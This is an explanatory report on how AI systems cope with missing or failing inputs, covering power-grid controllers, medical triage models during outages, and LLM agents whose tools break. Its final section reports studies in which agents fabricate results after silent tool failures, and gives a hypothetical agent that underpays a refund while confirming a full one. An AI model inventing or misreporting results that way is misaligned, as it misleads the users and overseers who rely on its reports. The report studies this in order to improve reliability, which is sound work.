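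An AI adviser in the control room might not have helped. Spain had shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, but staff connected and disconnected them by hand. Operators had disconnected some during the oscillations, when the voltage was low, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the capacity was connected. If a model had recommended at 12:32:10 that staff connect the rest, they would have had 47 seconds before the transformer near Granada disconnected, and the panel found that manual switching took too long. The panel recommended controlling the reactors automatically, which a local device could do without AI or a network by connecting a reactor when the voltage passes a limit.

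Europe's incident scale counts excessive voltage as an incident only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. In Spain, the voltage was more than 10% above its nominal level for only 16 seconds, according to a passage of the final report reproduced in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). An AI system that used this definition to trigger alarms would not have raised one during the event.

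Operators were also missing measurements before anything failed. They could not monitor or control most rooftop solar panels, many of which disconnected as the voltage rose. Digital Substation reported that there were too few high-resolution monitors to reconstruct the oscillations fully, even afterwards.

### Learned controllers with missing and false data

Researchers have tested how well AI copes with such gaps, mostly in simulation. A learned controller works out its own rules by trial and error in a simulated grid. Many of these experiments use or imitate Grid2Op, a simulator built for the "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions.

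Tjhay and colleagues corrupted the inputs to a trained controller for a small 14-node grid without changing the grid itself. At each five-minute step, there was a fixed chance that one more reading would drop to zero or become wrong. When that chance was 20%, the controller kept the grid running for about 95% as long as with correct data. In most of the random tests, survival time and total reward (the score the controller learned to maximise) stayed above 90% of normal, although the controller took more actions.

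The controller did far worse against a second program that had learned which readings to falsify, and when. Survival time, total reward and reward per action all fell below 30% of normal. The random tests were mild, which limits what they show about ordinary breakdowns, most of which aren't malicious. Each fault lasted six steps on average, so a 20% chance of a new one at each step means only about one bad reading at a time. A failed communications hub can remove every reading from a district at once, and the random tests don't show how the controller would handle such a common-cause failure.

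Correcting the data before the controller uses them seems to help. In *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*, Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026) corrected noisy demand readings by combining them with a forecast. They trained controllers and then, without further training, ran them through the same scenarios with uncorrected, corrected and true demand. Correction brought performance closer to that with true demand, and it helped more when the errors were larger than in training. However, the method needs new readings to keep arriving, because without them it has only the forecast.

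Controllers that share information depend on the network as well as on their own measurements. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) compared voltage controllers for solar plants trained for different amounts of communication, including none. All of them coped with 1% measurement noise, but those with more communication stayed closer to their noise-free performance. A controller trained to work alone doesn't need the network, but it gives up some performance even when the network is working. It may also still depend on its neighbours through the wires. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (2025) points out that when nearby nodes don't regulate their voltage, a single controller may have to act more strongly to keep its own within limits. So if half the controllers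 in a street shut down safely, the other half may have to make larger adjustments to compensate.

*FLARE* (Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, 2026) tests language models on a different job: after relays isolate the section damaged by a fault, the models decide which switches to operate to restore power to everyone else. Five models did this in 800 simulated cases, using measurements, customer calls and fault indicators. Their plans were scored by regret, which is 0 for matching the best plan found and 1 for doing no better than taking no action. With complete and correct data, the models' average regret ranged from 0.060 to 0.102. In the worst setting, where only a quarter of the measuring points reported and 30% of the fault indicators were wrong, it ranged from 0.089 to 0.172.

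Every model matched the best plan in at least half its attempts, but in the worst 5% each scored 0.81 or higher, nearly as bad as doing nothing. Conventional methods did better with noisy data. An idealised version of standard restoration software scored 0.054, compared with 0.089 for the best language model. The language models had 3 to 24 billion parameters and were small and old by the standards of late 2026, so stronger ones might well close that gap.

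A separate safety check blocked 15,706 of the models' proposed actions. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary replayed these actions and found that 96.4% would have broken a physical limit, most often by overloading equipment, so the check rarely blocked anything harmless. But it had access to the true state of the simulated grid. When measurements are missing, a real check would not, and would have to rely on some of the same doubtful data as the model.

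The experiment also provides little evidence about old data. In its "stale" setting, the readings were labeled as 45 minutes old but were current. A real reading from 45 minutes ago could show a line as working when it has since failed. The "stale" setting had the same error rates as the "noisy" one, with the label added, and no model's score differed between the two by more than 0.016.

All this evidence comes from simplified grids. *RL2Grid* (2025), a newer set of tests for learned controllers, acknowledges that its data are synthetic and that real operators manage hundreds or thousands of nodes. It also recommends testing the failure of every component in turn, as grid operators do, instead of picking failures at random.

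### Three fallbacks compared

When an AI controller can no longer rely on its data, it could hand control to fixed rules, freeze, or keep acting within limits that engineers approved in advance.

*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes a fallback in which the grid returns to deterministic N-1 dispatch, a fixed procedure that keeps it able to survive the loss of any one component. Clinics and lifts are exempt from power cuts, and other customers take turns going without if there isn't enough power for all of them. In a simulated day with a shortage, a cost-minimising controller cut 49.7 MWh from customers with medical or accessibility needs, while the fallback cut 14.2 MWh from them. The total cut was 76.5 MWh in both cases. Relative to their demand, these customers lost 5.61 times as much as everyone else under the controller and 0.69 times as much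 under the fallback. The controller's cost formula disadvantaged these customers, so the size of the improvement reflects that choice. The simulation still shows that a simple rule can protect the people who most need power without cutting more in total.

Mushkani designed this fallback for a controller that treats people unfairly or unsafely, not for lost data. Applying fixed rules also requires knowing the state of the grid, so a control room without measurements can't run them properly either. N-1 covers the loss of one component, but the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, concluded that the blackout resulted from a combination of factors beyond that criterion.

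A controller can freeze without any data by keeping the last setting that satisfied every limit at once. In a power grid, though, the range of settings that satisfy every limit can shrink in a second. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, applies a similar idea of joint feasibility to AI data centres, which have to meet energy, carbon and water limits together, and expects their range of workable options to shrink over the years.

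Suppose a power plant sends 140 MW to a town over two identical lines. Each carries 70 MW and has a limit of 100 MW. The controller loses its measurements and freezes the plant at 140 MW. Then a storm brings down one of the lines. The other now carries 140 MW, overheats and disconnects, and the town loses all its power from the plant. Cutting the output to 100 MW would have kept most of that power flowing. N-1 dispatch would have prevented the overload by holding the plant at 100 MW from the start.

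Something similar happened in Spain. Leaving some reactors disconnected was right while the voltage was low but wrong ten minutes later. Operators had also set the direct-current link to France to a constant power. Watt-Logic, an energy blog, reports that the link was still exporting 1,000 MW while the peninsula was running out of generation, which nobody would have chosen in those last seconds. Red Eléctrica (2025) defends the setting as a proven way to damp oscillations and says it did not reduce the support Spain received from Europe. Cutting exports had raised the voltage earlier that day, so it isn't clear that changing the setting would have prevented the collapse.

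The third fallback lets the controller keep acting, but only within approved limits. These limits can tighten as its data gets older. For example, suppose a line with a 100 MW limit was carrying 80 MW when last measured, and its load can grow by at most 1 MW a minute. After five minutes without data, the controller may add up to 15 MW. After 20 minutes, it may add nothing, though it may still reduce the load.

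It is hard to decide which actions are always safe. Disconnecting customers, for example, raised the voltage in Spain and can even deepen a power shortage. If a district uses 10 MW while its rooftop solar produces 12 MW, it sends 2 MW to everyone else, so disconnecting it makes the shortage 2 MW worse. According to Power Magazine, the panel suggested relays that check which way power is flowing and don't disconnect districts that are exporting it. A relay can make that check without a network.

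| Fallback | What it still needs | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dispatch with protected customers | A recent picture of the grid | Several components fail together |
| Freeze at the last feasible setting | Nothing | The grid changes |
| Act within an approved envelope | Limits set in advance and some local readings | Nobody planned for this kind of event |

Freezing is fine for a gap of a few seconds on a calm day. If the control room still has good measurements and only the AI is in doubt, fixed dispatch is better. When communications fail for longer, a controller with working local sensors should use an envelope, because it is the only one of the three that lets the controller respond to what it can still measure.

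### Returning to people and older machines

In voluntary guidance, CISA and its partners recommend that every process using AI be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control. They advise operators to set thresholds in advance for switching to the non-AI system, for instance when the AI's outputs fall below a performance or safety limit. They also advise operators to include AI failures in their emergency plans and to ask vendors whether products can work without a constant internet connection.

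A threshold on a model's outputs won't catch every case, because a recommendation based on false inputs can look normal. Operators also need limits on the inputs, such as a maximum share of measurements that can be missing or too old.

CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. It adds that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. The frequency calculation leaves no time for a person to step in, but operators can still follow CISA's advice if relays and simple local controllers make the decisions needed within seconds, and AI advises on decisions that can take minutes. People would check the settings of the relays and controllers in advance. A small local model could also make some of the fast decisions if engineers tested it as thoroughly as a relay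 and a simple limit could override it.

Manual control also depends on people who still know how to do the work and can talk to one another. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode their skills, a point Bainbridge made earlier about pilots and plant operators. Power Magazine reports that during the restoration in Spain and Portugal, voice communications failed at local distribution companies and power plants but kept working for the national grid operators. The panel recommended that grid operators and key power plants have at least 24 hours of voice and data links that don't rely on public telephone networks.

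## How should medical triage tools behave when records, tests or networks are unavailable?

Hospitals also go back to people and paper when their computers fail, and emergency departments still have to triage patients, quickly assessing who needs care first. The widely used Emergency Severity Index (ESI) runs from 1, for patients who need life-saving treatment immediately, to 5, for those who probably need no tests or procedures.

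Triage software takes in laboratory results, nurses' notes, records of past illness, and vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate. Related tools that warn staff when a hospital patient is getting worse use much the same inputs. A nurse can count breaths with a watch, but a blood result passes through an analyser, a laboratory system, a network and the record system before a model can use it.

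### Tests nobody ordered and results nobody can see

Triage tools often lack inputs even when nothing has failed, because clinicians don't order every test for every patient. *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of many critically ill patients. A clinician who expects a normal lactate may not measure it, so a missing result carries information about the patient, unless it is missing because the equipment broke.

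Prediction models can use the first kind of gap. In *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records*, Gao, Albu and colleagues (2025) predicted bloodstream infections in patients with catheters in large veins, using 30,862 periods of catheter use at a Belgian hospital. The best method filled each gap with a fixed value and flagged it as missing. At its best, this model ranked a patient who developed an infection above one who didn't 78.2% of the time, compared with 77.6% for a model that filled gaps with a typical value and no flag. The gain is small, and Gao and colleagues warn that it may not last if the pattern of missing data changes.

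An outage changes that pattern. Suppose an emergency department sees 1,000 patients. Doctors order a lactate test for the 300 who look ill, and 60 of them deteriorate. Of the other 700, only 14 do. A model trained on these patients, and based only on the lactate test, assigns a 2% risk to anyone without a result. If the laboratory system then fails, nobody has a result, so the model predicts that 20 of the next 1,000 patients will deteriorate, when the real number is 74. The 300 who look ill get the same 2% score as everyone else, although their risk is 20%.

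*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) reports a milder version of this problem. When testing patterns changed, predictions got worse if the model ignored those patterns. A model that also learned when staff ordered tests, and which of 21 tests they had done, performed better under these changes. But the experiment covered changes in medical practice, not the failure of a laboratory system.

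A triage tool therefore needs data on why a value is missing, which the ordering system can often supply if it is still running.

| What the tool finds | What the gap suggests about the patient | A reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| No order, and the laboratory is working | Probably lower risk | Use the gap as evidence |
| An order, but no result yet | Somebody was worried | Give a provisional score and update it later |
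| The laboratory or record system is down | Nothing | Use a score that doesn't need the test, and label it |

### One patient without a lactate result

Consider a risk model that adds 0.7 to the log-odds for each unit of lactate. The log-odds of a risk p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so a 50% risk has log-odds of zero. A patient with a lactate of 6 has a 50% risk. If the result is unavailable and the software fills in 1.5, a normal value, the log-odds become

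0 − 0.7 × (6 − 1.5) = −3.15

and the risk falls to 1 / (1 + e^3.15), or about 4%. With an alarm set at 10%, nothing sounds. The screen shows the same 4% that it would show for a patient whose measured lactate was 1.5, so this is a silent fault.

*Predicting venous thromboembolism among hospitalized adults* describes a planned model that would estimate the risk of blood clots in real time, filling in missing values with the median of the measured ones. The paper gives two reasons for this method that make sense on an ordinary day. Doctors order a test more often when they suspect an abnormal result, and more elaborate methods would require running additional models in real time.

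Here is what the main alternatives would do for the same patient. The details are invented.

| Method | Estimated risk | Alarm at 10%? |
|---|---|---|
| Use the true lactate of 6 | 50% | Yes |
| Fill in 1.5 | 4% | No |
| Reuse yesterday's lactate of 2 | 6% | No |
| Show a range, for lactates from 1 to 8 | 3% to 80% | Undecided |
| Use breathing rate in place of lactate | 19% | Yes |
| Abstain | None | No |

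Digitale and colleagues compared six ways of handling missing values, using 300 datasets they made by deleting values in various patterns from the records of 886 children in intensive care. Reusing the last recorded value filled the gaps most accurately and generally led to the best predictions, though only by an average of 1.28%. But intensive care staff measure most things every few hours, while someone who has just arrived at an emergency department may have no earlier result to reuse. Digitale and colleagues also found that the amount of missing data mattered more than the reason it was missing. This may not hold in an outage, because they trained and tested each model on the same kind of gap, whereas an outage changes the reason after training has finished.

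Reporting the risk as a range is the most honest option, and it shows whether the missing test matters. If the result could only move the risk between 2% and 5%, the alarm would stay off either way, and the tool could continue normally. If the range is 3% to 80%, the result could change the decision, so staff should try to get it another way, for example from a bedside analyser. But a nurse with 30 patients, all at "3% to 80%", can't use those ranges to decide whom to see first.

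A simpler score avoids this by relying on what staff can still measure. Suppose past patients who took 16 breaths a minute had an average lactate of 1.5, and the average rose by 0.15 for each additional breath per minute. This patient takes 32 breaths a minute, so the expected lactate is 3.9. The log-odds are 0.7 × (3.9 − 6) = −1.47, which gives a risk of 19%. Each additional breath per minute adds 0.105 to the log-odds to make up for the missing test. This score causes more false alarms, since someone who is breathing fast from pain or panic gets the same increase.

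Sun, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the implementation challenge of risk prediction model*, developed a way to derive risk scores that use fewer inputs by correcting the weights of the full model. *Study protocol for the design, implementation, and evaluation of the STRATIFY* describes a tool for emergency patients with heart failure that has a sub-model for every combination of missing results. If ten inputs can each be missing, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, too many to write by hand. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) describes training a model to rely as little as possible on inputs that are likely to be missing. All of these methods learn from past gaps, and few training records are likely to include a day when every laboratory result was unavailable.

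The alarm threshold also matters. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that one catastrophic miss in triage outweighs many false alarms, and that a system with an incomplete history should be quicker to escalate. If a miss does as much harm as k false alarms, the alarm should sound when the risk exceeds 1 / (1 + k). A threshold of 10% corresponds to k = 9. However, a lower threshold can't fully make up for a bad substitute value. Raising k to 20 lowers the threshold to 4.8%, which would catch this patient if the tool used yesterday's lactate but would still miss them if it used the filled-in value.

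Abstaining is safe only if staff can tell that the tool has abstained. Many warning tools stay silent when the risk is low, so staff cannot distinguish a tool that has stopped calculating from one that has calculated a low risk. A tool that cannot produce a score should display a message such as "No score: laboratory results unavailable since 14:10".

### What hospitals lose in an outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Staff had to repair each machine by hand. The American Hospital Association reported that day that some hospitals were barely affected, while others were delaying procedures or diverting patients (AHA, 2024). Some local emergency call centres were also down.

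*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) found disruption at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals (34%). To detect ransomware attacks, the researchers had already been probing hospitals' internet addresses from outside every three hours, and the data connections of their record systems every two and a half hours. They identified 1,098 affected services and classed 239 as directly relevant to patient care, including portals for patient records, access to scans, and fetal monitoring. Record connections at 52 organisations, which run 299 hospitals, stopped responding for a median of 5.1 hours. Some hospitals had disruptions of more than 48 hours.

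These figures show which services stopped responding, but not what happened to patients. A hospital whose portal was down may have had another way to open its records, and an outside scan can't detect failures in systems that can't be reached from the internet. The sample also included only organisations that use Epic's record software.

*Resilience in the Face of Disruption* puts the average downtime after a successful ransomware attack on a hospital at more than 24 days. A triage tool that abstains when laboratory results are missing is a nuisance during a five-hour outage, but a ransomware attack could leave the hospital without it for three weeks. A score that has been tested without laboratory results is therefore much more useful in a long outage.

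An attack on one hospital also affects its neighbours. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied two emergency departments near a healthcare organisation that was under attack for a month. Visits rose from 6,114 in the period before the attack to 7,039 during the attack and recovery. More ambulances arrived, patients waited longer, and more left without being seen. A triage tool in those departments would have had all its usual systems, but many of the additional patients probably had their records at the organisation under attack.

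None of these studies recorded what an AI triage tool did during the outage, or whether patients fared better where staff kept one running. Any argument for a particular fallback therefore has to rely on indirect evidence from experiments with deleted data and from events that resemble an outage in some respects.

The outages show which fallbacks would fail from the same cause as the original system. A model on the hospital's own computers keeps working when the internet connection fails, but in July 2024 a copy on a Windows machine running CrowdStrike's software could have crashed too. Tully and colleagues also found disruptions to heart monitoring, so even a score that needs only vital signs may have to accept readings that a nurse has taken by hand. The nurse could also work out the score from a printed card, which doesn't depend on computers or electronic monitors.

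When the network returns, staff who have worked on paper for hours still have to type their notes into the record. Until they do, a triage tool may treat a test ordered on paper as one that nobody ordered.

### Sepsis alerts in the first COVID-19 wave

A model can also become less reliable even when it receives all its inputs. In early 2020, many US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

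Three weeks before the first case, the 24 hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, the number of patients had fallen by 35% to 6,634, while alerts had risen by 43% to 1,363 a day. The share of patients with an alert therefore rose from 9% to 21%.

The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained of too many. It isn't clear whether the model had become less accurate, because Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker on average after hospitals cancelled planned operations. They point out that even correct alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time, and that hospitals' procedures for responding to them assumed bacterial sepsis, not a new virus. The episode at least shows that a hospital needs someone with the authority to switch a tool off quickly.

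### Language models with incomplete information

Recent experiments on missing information mostly involve language models. In *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked models to assign an Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level to each of 353 children, using records from one hospital's emergency department. They then removed either the vital signs or the physical examination and compared the models' answers with the levels that nurses had assigned. A model made a serious miss if it placed a high-risk, level 2 child at level 3, 4 or 5.

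| Model | Information | Disagreed with the nurse | Serious misses, share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Complete | 57.0% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o | No vital signs | 48.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o | No examination | 51.0% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Complete | 25.9% | 6.3% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | No vital signs | 29.8% | 6.8% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | No examination | 29.0% | 6.5% |

GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, agreed with nurses more often about how urgently children needed care when it did not have the children's vital signs. With complete records, it rated half the children as more urgent than the nurses had. Without vital signs, it did so less often, which removed many false alarms but more than tripled the serious misses. A hospital that tracked only overall agreement would have concluded that the tool worked better without vital signs.

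The small Qwen model, which Aljohani and colleagues had trained further on the same hospital's records, changed much less. It can also run on a hospital's own computers without an internet connection. However, the test removed one kind of information at a time from unusually complete records, and an outage may remove several. The nurses' levels are also an imperfect standard, since physicians who reviewed the first 100 cases agreed with the nurses on 74.

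If a model's performance changes little when an input is missing, the model may cope well without that input, or it may have made little use of it to begin with. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that the second explanation held in a different setting. The study gave six models growing portions of conversations between a nurse and a patient. Another language model wrote 425 of these conversations, and clinicians wrote 50. The score measured agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing, and penalized larger errors more heavily.

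With complete written records, the models scored between 0.592 and 0.701. They all did worse with the conversations, and hardly improved as they received more of each one. Deleting the opening exchange about the patient's main complaint changed the results, but deleting later parts, which contained vital signs and medical history, made almost no difference. Missing vital signs would therefore have had little effect, but only because the models weren't using them properly.

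Srirag and colleagues also let each model choose between giving a triage level and waiting for more information, a form of abstention. Most models gave a level early. Three clinicians who read 50 of the same conversations tended to wait longer, and they scored between 0.887 and 0.943, compared with 0.295 for the best model. Newer models have since replaced those tested, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and most of the conversations were artificial. Even so, a system that doesn't wait when more information is available is unlikely to abstain at the right moments in an outage.

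### Casualties in smoke and darkness

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has run the most realistic tests of triage in bad conditions. In its Triage Challenge, teams built drones and ground robots to find and assess casualties, and algorithms to predict which patients would need life-saving treatment.

The algorithm contest is the most directly relevant to missing records. DARPA's *Tackling Complex Data* reports that in 2025 the organisers added noise to the data from trauma patients and sometimes removed a sensor. Each algorithm ran three times, once with expanded health records, once with basic records and once with vital signs only. The winning team, MSAI, scored 25.87, 25.99 and 25.53, so its score barely changed without records. Coordinated Robotics, in second place, fell from 26.40 to 24.40.

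That drop may be larger than it looks. Two other teams scored exactly 16.67 in all three runs, perhaps because their algorithms gave the same answer regardless of the data. If a fixed answer earns 16.67, Coordinated Robotics lost about a fifth of its lead over that baseline. Still, the results suggest that a good algorithm can do most of this job with vital signs alone, at least for trauma patients, whose injuries may matter more than their medical history.

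The robots' results depended more on the conditions. DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* gives the scores for two courses in 2025, a simulated plane crash and a night ambush. The team DART came first on the plane crash course with 536 points but fourth on the night course with 192. UAS-DTU scored 109 on the plane crash course but came within a point of first place at night. The courses differed in more than light, so darkness may not explain all of the change. Still, the plane crash scores alone would have been a poor basis for choosing a system to use at night.

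The DARPA Triage Challenge finals took place in Texas in November 2026. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes a simulated tornado that struck an open-air market and left 54 casualties, some trapped in collapsed buildings and basements. RoboScout, a University of Maryland team with custom drones and three robot dogs, won the $1.5 million grand prize. DARPA lists DART as the runner-up, although it won three of the four skill tests: finding casualties, rapid triage and assessing injuries. RoboScout won the fourth, for measuring vital signs.

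DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* describes a grand prize that depended on how well machines and medics worked together. Half the score came from how quickly and accurately the machines located and classified casualties, and the other half from treatment and evacuation. Teams earned a bonus if the machines ran autonomously at least 60% of the time, which favours designs that can keep working when an operator is busy or out of contact.

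### A weak tool or none

The case for keeping a weak tool running is strongest when there are far more patients than staff can see. Elenberg, who is on Carnegie Mellon University's team in the DARPA contest, says in eWeek's *Inside DARPA's High-Stakes Challenge to Build Life-Saving Robots* that there are not enough responders for mass-casualty incidents.

A rough calculation shows how much a mediocre tool can help. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports on a model that caught 62% of sepsis cases across 31,951 hospitalisations, with six false alerts for every true one and an alert for about 12% of patients without sepsis. If 100 people are waiting, ten of them critically ill, and staff can examine 20 in the next hour, they would reach about two of the ten by seeing patients in order of arrival. A tool with the same error rates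 would flag about 17 people, including six of the ten, so staff would reach three times as many critically ill patients by examining the flagged people first.

*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that alert systems were associated with a 19% lower risk of death. This is some evidence that the systems help in real hospitals, but they were in ordinary use and had not lost access to laboratory results.

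If missing inputs cut the tool's detection rate to 12%, the same as its false-alarm rate, it would do no better than order of arrival. It could harm patients if staff trusted it over their own judgement. Suppose an experienced nurse walking through the waiting room would pick out five of the ten critically ill patients. Relying on the broken tool instead would mean reaching three fewer of them in the first hour.

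The argument depends on whether staff can tell when a tool has stopped being useful. Michigan's nurses noticed when there were too many alerts, but too few are harder to notice because a missing alert gives nobody a reason to check. The lactate example and GPT-4o's serious misses are both failures of this kind. Asking a second model may not help, since Srirag and colleagues found that the models agreed with one another more than with the correct answers. Neither they nor Aljohani and colleagues tested whether clinicians would notice a degraded score, so it is unknown how often they would.

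The argument for a weak tool therefore applies to a reduced score tested on bedside signs alone and labelled as reduced on the screen, but not to a full model that replaces missing values with normal ones. During an outage, a reduced score should only move patients up the queue. A high score from a fast pulse and rapid breathing is a good reason to see someone sooner, but a low score without laboratory results shouldn't make anyone wait longer than a nurse thinks they should. Nurses can apply that rule only if they still practise triage without the software, just as pilots need to practise flying by hand.

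## Do AI agents notice broken tools, and what do they do next?

Almost everything a software agent receives about the outside world is text from its tools, so it usually can't check that text the way a triage nurse can, by looking up from the screen at the patient. The agent's language model writes a request, such as a database query or a payment instruction. An ordinary program, called the client, carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reads the whole conversation and writes another request or a final answer.

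Woo, Conde and Reviriego explain in *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) that a tool failure reaches the model only as more text in the conversation. An explicit fault appears as an error message or a timeout notice, while a silent one looks like an ordinary result. An empty list, for example, could mean that no records match or that the search broke.

### One refund, three faults

Suppose an airline cancels a customer's trip, and the customer asks a travel company's agent for a refund. The booking includes a flight for €310, a hotel for €180 and insurance for €25, for a total of €515. The agent has to look up the booking, send the payment and email the customer.

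The database might return a "service unavailable" error. The agent waits a few seconds and tries again. If the database is still down, the agent tells the customer that it can't open the booking. This is an explicit fault, and the customer loses some time because of it.

Now suppose the database returns only the flight and the hotel, with no error. The agent adds them up, pays €490 and emails the customer to confirm a full refund. The log contains no errors, so nobody notices the missing €25 unless the customer checks.

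The agent may also be unable to tell whether the payment went through. It sends €515 and gets no answer for 30 seconds. Either the request never arrived, or the payment service paid and its reply got lost. Woo and colleagues warn that a timeout doesn't prove that the action failed. If the payment went through in 40% of such timeouts, an agent that always tries again would pay 40% of these customers twice, while one that always gives up would leave the other 60% without their money. The agent can avoid both mistakes by asking the payment service whether it already has a refund on record for this booking. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that common agent designs and tests skip this step because they treat a tool's reply as an accurate account of what happened.

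### How often agents notice

Researchers measure how agents respond to broken tools by causing failures on purpose, a method called fault injection. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 tasks, in settings such as a file system and a trading account. In some trials a tool returned an explicit error, and in others a plausible wrong value, such as a number 20 to 60% off.

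The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault, sometimes because the test environment produced errors of its own. If that background rate applied everywhere, the agents caught about 88% of the explicit errors and

(58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) ≈ 44%

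of the wrong values.

Wrong values did little measurable damage to the finished tasks, but the score compared only the final records. The fault changed what the agent read without changing the underlying records, so an agent that told its user the wrong account balance could still get full marks.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) checked the answers four models gave on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, across 2,100 runs with faults. They counted an answer as fabricated if the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported result, and as an honest failure if it reported the problem or gave no result.

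| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data, no error | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Incomplete data was the worst fault for every model. The 38.3% figure probably understates the danger, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault was triggered, there was nothing to cut, so the data didn't change. In 91% of runs with incomplete or garbled data, agents repeated the affected call at most once.

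A third experiment also varied how long the fault lasted. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, built 400 tasks from 270 simulated tools and tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An agent could recover by trying again if the fault was temporary. If it was permanent, the agent had to find another tool or, where none existed, stop. These are the average recovery rates for agents whose instructions warned that tools might fail:

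| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 81% | 38% |
| Plausible but wrong output | 28% | 18% |

Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when nothing failed, 49% with a temporary explicit error and under 6% with a temporary silent error. Calling the tool a second time would have fixed either error.

Smaller tests have mostly produced similar results. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations ten times on each fault. The configurations passed an average of 9.2 out of ten runs when the tool visibly failed, and 4.8 when it returned poor data.

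*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) shows that agents cope with occasional faults in simple bookings, which is compatible with the other studies, although the results appear to disagree. It tested one kind of fault at a time on agents using a single older model, apparently Gemini 2.0 Flash. They succeeded in 97.5% of episodes with partial responses, 98.75% with timeouts and 93.75% when a service limited how often they could call it. Gupta ran 80 episodes per fault, so the best and worst results differ by only four successes (79 and 75). The faults also struck calls at random, and many may not have mattered, whereas Kaynar and colleagues aimed theirs at a call that the task needed.

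### Model size, reasoning and warnings

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, tested whether larger models avoid this problem. They used two open models from OpenAI, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools. To choose realistic faults, the researchers classified 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes from 1,774 public MCP projects. They then ran 25 tasks on both models, in three agent frameworks and under three conditions, three times each, for a total of 1,350 runs.

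The faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Under faults, the larger model did not keep a larger share of its normal score than the smaller model did, and it finished 91.1% of its tasks while the smaller model finished 95.6%. The difference in completion may be due to chance, and the estimate for scores is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit from size. The larger model also encountered more faults per run (4.6, compared with 3.9).

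The other evidence suggests that size helps a little. Among six open models in Zhu and colleagues' study, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in success when tools worked, but only 4.9 points in recovery when they failed. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters fabricated answers in 18.7% of runs, compared with 25.9% for the 8-billion version. Newer models have replaced even the strongest ones in these studies, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The smaller gain in recovery should worry developers more than the exact rates, because a model's score with working tools is a poor guide to how it handles broken ones.

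Two studies conflict on whether reasoning helps agents handle broken tools. Kaynar and colleagues found that fabrication rose by 8.3 points when they stopped agents from writing out their reasoning. Kraishan compared models that reason at length before acting with closely related models that don't, and found that the reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often and changed their plans more often, with no difference in recovery. Both findings could be true if writing a sentence about each tool result prompts an agent to examine it, while making a long plan leads the agent to overlook it. Neither study tested that explanation.

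The studies disagree more sharply about whether warnings help. Kraishan added a line telling agents to check each tool result, and it made no difference. Zhu and colleagues warned agents about tool failures and described ways to recover, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate with temporary silent faults rose from 7% to 43%. Zhu's warning was more specific, which may explain much of the difference. The faults in Zhu's study may also have been easier to spot, since the examples include negative stock counts, which are impossible, while a price that is 30% too high can look plausible.

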